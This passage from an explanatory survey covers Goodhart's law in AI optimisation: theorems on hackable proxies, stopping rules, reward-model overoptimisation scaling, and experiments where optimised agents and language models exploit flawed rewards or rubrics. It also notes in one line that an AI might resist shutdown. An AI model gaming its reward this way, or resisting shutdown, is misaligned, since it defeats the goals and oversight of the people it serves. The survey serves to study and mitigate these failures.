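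Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance says that in every feasible state that maximises G, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. When this holds, fully optimising the proxy never maximises G, because it drives all the omitted features to their minimum. The condition fails if, for example, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Putting everything into y then maximises both the goal and the proxy, because each unit of y adds twice as much to the goal as a unit of x.

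The stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature start above its minimum and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the starting state. This is true from (3, 3), because no state with y at 0 has a G above 4.25, but false from (2, 2). Actual Balance therefore distinguishes these two cases, which compactness does not. It also needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, so it doesn't matter which formula represents G.

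If Actual Balance holds, the harm follows directly from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, so the main question is whether the condition holds in a given case. Neth argues that it often does, because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that counts publications might gain from writing more papers of slightly less significance, but papers of no significance would leave it worse off than before, however many it published. Designers don't need a formula for G to ask whether losing an omitted feature entirely would outweigh any gain in the measured ones, but they can only ask this about features they have thought of.

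A designer can also use the size of the loss to decide how much effort a better proxy is worth. Neth measures the loss in two ways. Compared with the best feasible state, it is 2.40 from either starting point. Compared with the status quo, it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Working out the true goal and optimising it directly is worthwhile if the effort, measured in the same units, is less than 2.40, even for the designer who starts at (2, 2) and gains from the proxy.

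### Protecting the omitted features

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to let the objective refer to the whole state, so that the optimiser raises the proxy while keeping every omitted feature constant. From (3, 3), this means holding y at 3 and raising x to 3.58. G then ends at 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. However, there are many omitted features, and the designer may not be able to list them all.

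Their other remedy is to revise the proxy over time. At each review, the designer chooses the features that currently add most to G per unit of resources. Suppose the optimiser has gone from (2, 2) to (4, 2). A small increase in y now uses a quarter of the resources that the same increase in x would, so the designer makes y the proxy. The optimiser then reduces x to increase y, and G rises from 6 to 6.64 by the time both equal 3.32. If the designer missed the next review, the optimiser would continue until x reached 0.

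Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions keep improving G, up to a point, if the optimiser changes the world slowly enough between reviews and doesn't waste resources. If it could waste resources, it might destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only plan with a guarantee would be to switch it off at once. Combining the remedies does better still, because G converges to its highest feasible value if the proxy always contains the features that are most and least valuable per unit of resources and the optimiser holds the others constant.

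Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and know how much each one adds to the goal in every state, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He instead recommends "chill optimization", in which the designer builds the best proxy available, optimises it, stops when the goal G starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether G is rising or falling. In the table, it would stop the optimiser in the middle row, where G is 6.58 or 6.

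Following the advice does not guarantee the best state, and following it gains nothing if G falls from the first step. Neth also points out that the direction of G can be hard to judge. The effects of optimisation may arrive late, and G may fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while optimising the proxy is still doing good. An institution may have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Using several proxies at once helps, but only with features that at least one of them measures.

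### Proxies that never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can avoid the problem by choosing the omissions well. They call a proxy M and a goal G hackable if there are two policies where M is higher for one and G is higher for the other. If no such pair exists, the proxy and goal are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never reduce the goal.

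Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its score is the total value of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks attic plus bedroom above the kitchen |

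The first row shows that a designer can sometimes leave out a feature that matters without doing harm. But this depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time gives a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 0.5, while always cleaning the kitchen gives 0 and 1. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, so the pair in the first row becomes hackable.

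Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose any probabilities for its actions, the pair M and G is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The reason is that both scores are linear. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and its score is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. The gradients of M and G are therefore fixed arrows in the space of frequencies. Scale both arrows to length 1, call them m and g, and let the angle between them be φ. Now change the policy slightly in the direction m − g. M changes at the rate

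m · (m − g) = 1 − cos φ,

and G changes at the rate

g · (m − g) = cos φ − 1.

Unless φ is zero, M rises and G falls by the same amount. So even a proxy with an optimisation efficiency of 0.9999 is hackable if the policy has room to move a little in every direction. Skalse and colleagues also show that restricting the choice to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't remove that room.

Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies might remove this problem, since the harmful change may lead to a policy that isn't on the list. Skalse and colleagues claim that for any finite list, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the goal nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails if the frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. Along a line, each score can only rise steadily, fall steadily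 or stay the same, so two scores that vary and don't agree must rank the policies in opposite orders. The paper also extends the analysis to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of how the world responds to their actions. Such a model can reverse the ranking of two policies, as a faulty reward can, and even a finite list doesn't guarantee that a safe inaccurate model exists.

Hackability is a demanding test, because one pair of wrongly ranked policies is enough to fail it, even if no optimiser would ever move from one to the other. The proxy and goal in the earlier two-dial example fail, although optimising the proxy completely still gave the designer most of the available gain. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

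*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suggests an alternative definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this definition, hacking occurs only when the proxy correlates with the goal under the reference policy, but the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the goal than the reference policy. Gans's three-answer example meets this definition because the proxy correlated well with quality at the start, but fully optimising it made quality worse. Like Actual Balance, the definition compares the outcome with doing nothing, which is usually the comparison a designer wants.

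### Why the optimiser turns

A proxy that could mislead an optimiser will not necessarily do so on the path the optimiser takes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same frequencies to work out when it will. Each possible policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are its frequencies, with later steps counting for less. Together, the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners include all the policies that never choose at random.

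Inside the polytope, an optimiser that takes the steepest route moves straight along m. The arrows m and g never change direction, so if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, G rises until the path hits a face of the polytope. The path eventually hits one because frequencies can't be negative. The optimiser then has to slide along the face in whichever direction still raises M, and G may fall in that direction.

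Suppose a recommender picks one of three kinds of video. Clickbait gets 1 unit of clicks, tutorials get 0.8 and spam gets none. The true value to the viewer is 0.6 for clickbait, 1 for tutorials and 0 for spam. The recommender starts by showing each kind a third of the time.

| Stage | Clickbait | Tutorials | Spam | Clicks (M) | True value (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
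| Path reaches the face | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Clicks at their maximum | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At first the recommender mainly removes spam, which raises both scores. Once the spam has gone, it can raise clicks only by replacing tutorials with clickbait. The angle between the arrows is 34 degrees throughout, so the proxy is as accurate as before, but no remaining change raises both scores. Neth's example follows the same pattern, with the limit on resources in place of the face.

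The optimiser ends at a corner, which a basic theorem of linear programming shows is always possible when the score and the limits are linear. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* refers to this theorem after claiming that the best solution to any problem tends to lie at the extremes. The best policy for the true goal is also at a corner, the one where the recommender shows only tutorials. An extreme result is therefore not a sign of failure in itself, and the damage comes from ending at the wrong corner.

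In larger problems the path can hit many faces, and G may start to fall at any of the turns. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in M per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. Each turn therefore takes the optimiser further from the direction of m, which makes G more likely to fall as optimisation pressure grows. A smaller angle between m and g makes a fall in G less likely.

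The geometry also leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer doesn't know where g points but is sure that it lies within an angle φ of m. G can fall only if the optimiser is moving at more than 90 degrees to g, and that is possible only if it is moving at more than 90° − φ to m. The cosine of 90° − φ is sin φ. So the designer should stop as soon as

gain in M per unit of distance < sin φ × the gain when moving straight along m.

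In the video example, the gain in clicks per unit of distance drops to 19% of its original rate when the path reaches the face. With φ = 34°, the threshold is 56%, so the designer stops at the face with G = 0.78. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 5° would have a threshold of 9%, continue, and end with G = 0.60.

The rule is cautious because it stops when performance on any goal within the permitted angle might fall. If clicks had been a perfect measure of value, a designer who allowed for 34 degrees would still have stopped at 0.91 and missed the last 0.09.

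Karwowski and colleagues measured how optimising a proxy can lower the true reward, and how much is lost by preventing this, in small artificial environments such as grids, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. They mixed pairs of random reward functions in different proportions to create proxies at various distances from the true reward, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. That figure depends on how they chose the environments and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often a carefully designed proxy fails. It also excludes proxies that did harm from the start. They also found that the true reward fell further when the proxy was further from it and when the agent gave more weight to the future, but the number of states had no significant effect.

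The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The loss was smallest in the random worlds, where the median was about 0.1% and a minority of runs raised the average to about 10%. It was largest on grids where the agent could slip off a cliff. Karwowski and colleagues had hoped for smaller losses, and recommend the method mainly where the true reward must not fall. They also sketch a version in which the designer gathers more information about the goal each time the rule halts optimisation, then continues with a better proxy, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest.

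The stopping rule requires a trustworthy bound on the angle. In the experiments, the angle could be calculated because the true reward was known. Where it isn't known, Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive judgements of the true goal, such as those of experts. Omitted features can make the angle large. If a goal is the sum of four features with arrows of equal length at right angles to one another, a proxy that includes two of them is 45 degrees away from the goal, and one that includes only one is 60 degrees away. The thresholds are then 71% and 87% of the original rate of gain, so the designer should stop early. But a designer who doesn't realise that the missing features matter would estimate the angle as zero and, following the rule, would run the optimiser all the way to the proxy's maximum.

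## Experiments in which the true goal can be measured

Karwowski and colleagues could test their stopping rule because they had defined the true reward themselves. Other researchers have run similar experiments with chatbots, traffic and medicine. They choose a trusted measure, often called the gold score, to stand in for the true goal, G. They then write or train a proxy, M, that only approximates it, optimise M alone, and plot both scores as the optimisation pressure grows. The gap between the curves is the discrepancy, ξ, which a designer normally can't see.

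The weakness of this design is that the gold score is itself a stand-in for the true goal. In most of the chatbot experiments it comes from a large reward model, whose own errors the experiment can't measure. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, an optimiser that exploits it raises both scores, and the experiment records a success. The measured gap between the proxy and the goal can therefore be smaller than the real one. *Correlated Proxies* found that strong enough optimisation could exploit its gold score too, and for that reason did not train a chatbot directly on that score for comparison.

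The problem remains when experimenters choose the true goal, G, by hand. Two of the studies below simulate patients with type 1 diabetes. In one, G is the total cost of treatment and the proxy is a measure of health risk. In the other, G is the patient's health and the proxy prioritises the price of insulin. Both show that optimising one measure can make the other worse, but neither establishes which one a designer should choose as the goal.

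### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The founding study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold score and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning.

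Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and measure G from its starting level. The gold scores fitted

best-of-n: G = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d × (α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues arrived at these forms by trying several on the data, and they have no derivation for them. But the best-of-n formula did pass a real test. They had settled on it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

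For best-of-n, G peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and falls back to its starting level when d reaches twice that value. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. If a better proxy halved β, the peak would double to 2.5, but reaching it would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers. With only 300 answers to pick from, G would be about 1.70 for the better proxy and 1.23 for the original.

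Gao and colleagues connect the constants to regressional and extremal error, two of the kinds in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. The proxy's score rises roughly in proportion to d. If M gains 1.4 for each unit of d and G at first gains only 1.0, the difference of 0.4 is an early loss of efficiency, which they interpret as regressional error. The later decline in G comes from the β term, which they attribute mainly to extremal error because, they argue, regressional error with normal noise can't produce a decline.

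That argument implies another cause but doesn't identify it. Errors that depend on quality can also make G fall, as can a limit that forces the optimiser to trade one feature for another. Gao and colleagues suppose that the answers had drifted away from the reward model's training data, but they measured the distance from the starting model, not how well the training data covered the answers on which the scores diverged. With best-of-n, every answer still comes from the starting model. If the training answers came from it too, the 180,000 answers in the comparisons would include about 180 of the kind that a best-of-1,000 choice picks out, so there would be some coverage of such answers, though not much.

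Larger proxies did better, mainly because their β was smaller. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so a larger reward model softened the later decline but did little for the early loss. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result, so the proxy was limited by information rather than training time.

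Contrary to expectation, a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise any sooner than one with 1.2 billion. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between M and G was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when the gold score was the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was at most part of the cause.

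### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) and test it with newer models. Their gold score comes from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

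The peak rose linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99% of the variation in the peaks, against 57% for a rule in which the peak grows in proportion to the data. Under the square-root rule, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons should come by about 10,000. Matching that full improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, if the rule holds that far. The exact form of the rule is less certain than the slow growth, since a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about equally well.

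Aouad and colleagues also have a theory that explains the slowness. Suppose that the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If m is the number of comparisons, p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt and K the KL divergence, then no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pm)}).

The m comparisons involve at most 2m answers, and the designer knows nothing about the others. The designer is in effect choosing the best of those 2m, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a designer who optimises less than this leaves information unused, while optimising more relies on information the comparisons don't provide.

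Of these studies, this one comes closest to expressing poor coverage as a formula, but the formula predicts a plateau. In the proof, the proxy gives every answer outside the comparisons an average score, so optimisation does not favour any of them. A real reward model has to estimate those scores, and some of its estimates are too high. The experiment doesn't show where those errors were. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to locate the peak, so a designer without that score would still need a way to find it. They tested only best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a model against the proxies.

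### More capable agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied hand-written proxies, building nine across four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a road, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the errors into three kinds. A proxy can give the right considerations the wrong weights, use a different quantity to capture the same idea (such as average speed instead of commuting time), or measure the right thing in only part of the system (such as speed only near a junction).

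They then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their neural networks. For five of the nine proxies, performance on the true goal fell as capability grew, abruptly in four of them. The clearest case is a motorway where cars join from a slip road and the proxy is average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled, which slowed the others slightly. Networks beyond a certain size kept the car stopped on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the wait on the slip road made the average commute much longer.

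A designer who plans to watch the trend and stop in time would have little warning of an abrupt change like this. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector scored under 60% on at least one of the five tasks, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

The finding about capability seems to conflict with the result from Gao and colleagues, whose larger language model over-optimised no more than the smaller one. But they compared the models at equal distances from where each had started, whereas in the traffic task a larger network found a strategy that the smaller ones had not found.

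Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G over 30 runs of each agent. It stayed positive in most cases, even for agents that had done badly on the goal. A positive correlation means that an agent's runs with higher proxy scores also tend to score higher on the goal, which can be true even when all of its runs score lower on the goal than another agent's. A designer who monitors only the correlation during deployment would therefore miss the agent's poor performance on the goal.

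These proxies had no training data, so coverage here means whether the designer would have pictured the situations in which the damage occurred. A car parked indefinitely on a slip road is probably a situation the designer would have missed. The COVID proxy left out political cost, and the larger networks imposed restrictions early, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. Early restrictions are an ordinary case, and anyone who had thought of the missing term could have foreseen the trouble. Pan and colleagues did not separate these two kinds of failure.

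### A bound from the correlation

*Correlated Proxies* reused three of these tasks and added a chatbot and a small grid world. In all five environments, optimising a correlated proxy left the designer worse off than the reference policy would have, which is how the paper defines hacking.

The definition also gives a guarantee, and the proof is short. Express both scores in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. If their correlation is r, then

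M = r × G + √(1 − r²) × u,

where u is the part of the proxy unrelated to the goal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new policy can raise the average of u by at most √χ², where chi-squared divergence is

χ² = (sum of new probability² / old probability) − 1.

This is the quantity inside the Rényi divergence of order 2, less one. Assuming the worst about u leaves

gain in G ≥ (gain in M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

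The bound can be tight, as it is for Gans's three answers, where the correlation is 0.88. For the policy that gives A 96% of the time and C 4%, χ² is 0.96, and the bound guarantees an average quality of at least 0.83. The actual average is 0.88. For the policy that always gives C, χ² is 49, and the bound guarantees at least 0.37, while the actual quality is 0.40.

A designer can estimate r by grading a sample of the reference policy's ordinary output, which is much easier than checking everything. But rare answers can also distort this estimate. A designer who graded 100 answers and happened to miss C would find a correlation of exactly 1 between A and B. The penalty term would then vanish, and the bound would appear to permit any amount of optimisation.

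The probabilities in the formula describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action at each step, and small differences in action can add up. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision stayed close to the reference policy as measured by KL, yet the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one answer and stops, the two comparisons are equivalent. The researchers prefer χ² to KL because, like Rényi divergence, it gives more weight to large increases in probability.

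Nobody can calculate these frequencies exactly in a complex simulation, so the researchers trained a second network to tell which of the two policies a situation came from, and derived a penalty from its output. The table gives the median G over five training runs; a higher G is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on G |
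|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

In every environment, optimising the proxy alone was much worse than doing nothing. The χ² penalty recovered about 85% of the available improvement in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic. For the chatbot, its advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between training runs. The figures somewhat overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because they are for the penalty strength that gave the best result on G. A designer who can't measure G would have to guess that strength, though the χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

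This study comes closest to showing where M and G diverge. The researchers plotted both for the situations each policy reached. Under the reference policy, M and G rose together, but the optimised policies usually ended up in situations with high M and low G that the reference policy almost never reached. This is direct evidence for extremal error in these five environments. When a proxy is written by hand, situations that are rare under the reference policy are the closest equivalent to "unexamined" ones.

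### Grading the steps of an argument

In mathematics, experimenters can use an answer key as the gold score, which removes most of the doubt about whether that score is correct. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Reward Under Attack* to study process reward models, which score each step of reasoning instead of the final answer. They trained a small language model on competition problems using only the scores from one process reward model, either Skywork or Qwen.

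The scores rose to between 0.8 and 1.0 out of 1, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. When optimised against Skywork, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong reasoning. Rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, so much of the gain came from style. When optimised against Qwen, the model ended up writing only one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step. Because the small model's accuracy was close to zero throughout, the experiment is stronger evidence that optimisation failed to help than that it did harm.

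Some of Tiwari and colleagues' earlier tests of the reward models had been reassuring. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the scores from Qwen or from a larger version of Skywork. Qwen had also resisted a direct search for token strings that would inflate its scores on flawed solutions. But when a model was trained against Qwen, Qwen gave a perfect score to the empty sentence within 100 training steps. A proxy can pass a check on ordinary data, and even withstand a deliberate attack, and still fail when a model trains against it.

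The researchers did not measure what the reward models' training data covered, but poor coverage may not be the best explanation for Qwen. Each solution's score was that of its worst step, and Qwen scores steps on whether they are wrong. An opening remark is a common step and contains no mistake. The score left out whether the solution made progress towards an answer, so this failure looks more like the omitted features of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell than like an unusual answer that the training data did not cover.

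### Grading with rubrics

Essays and medical advice have no answer key, but models can be trained on them with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This breaks a vague judgement into small checks, but the judge can still misapply a criterion, or the list can be incomplete.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates marking errors from gaps in the rubric itself. In one experiment on medical questions, the researchers trained a model with a strong judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those from before training. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Careless marking can't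 explain much of this difference, because the same class of judge reached both verdicts. The trained model's answers met more of the rubric's criteria but got worse in ways the rubric left out, such as precision, relevance and brevity.

The second verdict depends on the judges' taste, and AI judges have biases of their own, but other work is consistent with it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate aspects of quality and found that some aspects got steadily worse as the total score rose. The model favoured aspects that many criteria covered, so a rubric with nothing missing can still fail if it covers some aspects with more criteria than others. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a fault in the marking, where a judge gives a high mark to empty assurances or generic safety advice although the required content is absent. Qwen accepted a similarly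 empty sentence.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) handles the problem of an untrustworthy gold score more carefully than most papers. It uses a stronger judge as the gold score, but considers only whether the gap between the two judges grows during training, not how large it is, because a constant bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover a bias that depends on what the model writes. If the stronger judge also overrates confident padding, the gap will stay small while the padding increases.

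In these experiments the rubric fails by undercounting known kinds of quality, and this can happen in ordinary answers. Checking unusual prompts would do little to reveal the failure, but asking a judge for an overall opinion revealed it at once.

### Which remedies worked

KL penalties have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on G was the same as stopping earlier, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings. The chatbot row in the table above is consistent with this finding, because the penalty turned a collapse to 9.16 into a small gain over the reference policy, and stopping in time might have done the same. A KL penalty can therefore limit the damage without improving the proxy. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, even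 a well-chosen penalty brought almost no improvement over the reference policy. These limitations are more ordinary than the heavy-tailed failure in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by averaging, in the hope that an answer that exploits one model's mistake won't score well on the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. The ensembles did better than single models but did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the models in an ensemble shared some errors.

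Suppose that longer answers were better throughout the training data, but none ran past 500 words. Every member of the ensemble learns to score longer answers higher, so all of them may give a high score to an answer of 3,000 words, even though none has seen one that long. Their agreement then looks like confidence, but averaging can't remove an error that all the members share. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it favours the answers that all the members overrate.

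Ensemble members differ more when they start from different initial training runs on text, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that these ensembles did better than ones whose members differed only in the final stage of training. *UMM-RM* (2025) recounts a comparison in which ensembles whose members each had small adjustments throughout the network resisted hacking better than ensembles that shared one network and differed only in a final layer. But this diversity can't remove errors in the labels, because all the members learn from the same ones. Eisenstein and colleagues' result doesn't by itself show whether the shared errors came from missing data or from graders who were consistently wrong.

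Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models that have different weaknesses. An answer would then have to score highly both on a model that rewards elaborate reasoning and on one that rewards anything without a mistake in it. They did not test this, and elaborate reasoning with well-hidden mistakes might score highly on both.

Fresh labels on what the optimised model now writes attack the problem of missing data directly. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if optimisation over a total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model that has the same α and β. Each round covers d/k, and adding the rounds together gives

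G = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

The benefit is βd ln k, so new labels offset the later decline but don't change the early loss of efficiency. The formula also implies that k rounds raise the highest attainable G by a factor of k. This can't go on indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the result to break down beyond some number of rounds. The formula also assumes that distances add up from one round to the next. Gao and colleagues derive the result but leave testing it to others.

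*MetaRubric* applies a similar idea to rubrics by revising the criteria during training in response to what the model writes. This could catch empty assurances soon after the model starts producing them, if whoever revises the rubric recognises them as empty.

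## Studies of people writing and testing reward functions

Other studies examine proxies that people tried to get right, whereas researchers in the experiments above mostly made their proxies imperfect on purpose. These studies look at which mistakes people make and which situations they fail to check. Most of them concern reward functions, the formulas that set how many points an agent earns at each step of reinforcement learning.

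### Thirty experts and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, write a reward function for a simple task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true goal, G, is the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent isn't hungry.

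To write the proxy, M, participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have copied G by giving 1 point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from that, but 97% of participants also rewarded or penalised something else.

The right behaviour scored best under 83% of the submitted functions when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. This means 16 of the 30 experts had written a faulty proxy.

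One participant's function gave −0.05 points for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.5 points a step. Eating raises this to 1 point a step for about ten steps, until thirst returns, a gain of about 5 points. The agent must then walk back hungry and thirsty, losing 0.55 points a step compared with staying at the water. The trip is worthwhile if the water is 3 steps from the food, because the walk back loses only 1.65 points. At 9 steps, the agent scores best by staying at the water and never eating, because the walk back loses 4.95 points and on 61% of outward walks the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

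This participant ranked the four conditions sensibly but didn't work out how the points would add up. According to Booth and colleagues, this mistake was the main cause of faulty reward functions. While working, 83% of participants talked about how good each condition was in itself, but only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Poor coverage probably explains less. Most functions failed in layouts with food and water in opposite corners, which made up a third of the possible layouts. The software picked a new layout at random for each agent, and participants had to train at least three agents, so each participant had at least a 70% chance of getting one of these layouts.

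The study covers one task and one hour of work. It had only 30 participants, so the true share of faulty functions among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at the result, changed the function and tried again. This selects for functions that work well with the algorithm used in the trials but may do badly with a different one.

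To measure this overfitting, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the grid task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on G. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. The discount factor sets how much less an agent values later points than immediate ones. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 functions that participants had written, the correlations between the rankings from different pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

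These rankings use G summed over the whole of training, so a function that produces the right behaviour slowly ranks below one that produces it quickly. The low correlations therefore show that the combination of learning speed and final behaviour depends heavily on the algorithm, but not that the functions stop describing the task when the algorithm changes.

Among participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 of 22 had overfitted by the study's definition. The researchers tested each participant's functions with three standard algorithms and counted overfitting if any discarded function clearly beat the submitted one with any of the three. This test is loose because a participant with four functions faces nine comparisons and can fail one of them even after submitting the best function overall. The margin was also small, averaging four steps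 out of 200, and the test ignored the algorithm that the participant had chosen. But some of the losses were large. One participant discarded a function that kept the agent fed for about 28 steps out of 200 and submitted one that kept it fed for only 0.2 steps with the same algorithm.

### The crash rate that a reward function implies

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten of these closely, asking the papers' authors for missing details, and developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the function, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

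| Check | What counts as failing | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of its outcome, without a safeguard | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting far more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained cars learn bad behaviour that the function rewards | No blatant case, one mild one |
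| Missing outcomes | Leaving out something that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Counting the same damage twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the function until the agent performs well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Leaving out details needed to define the task | 9 of 10 |

One paper's function penalised changing lanes, for example, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

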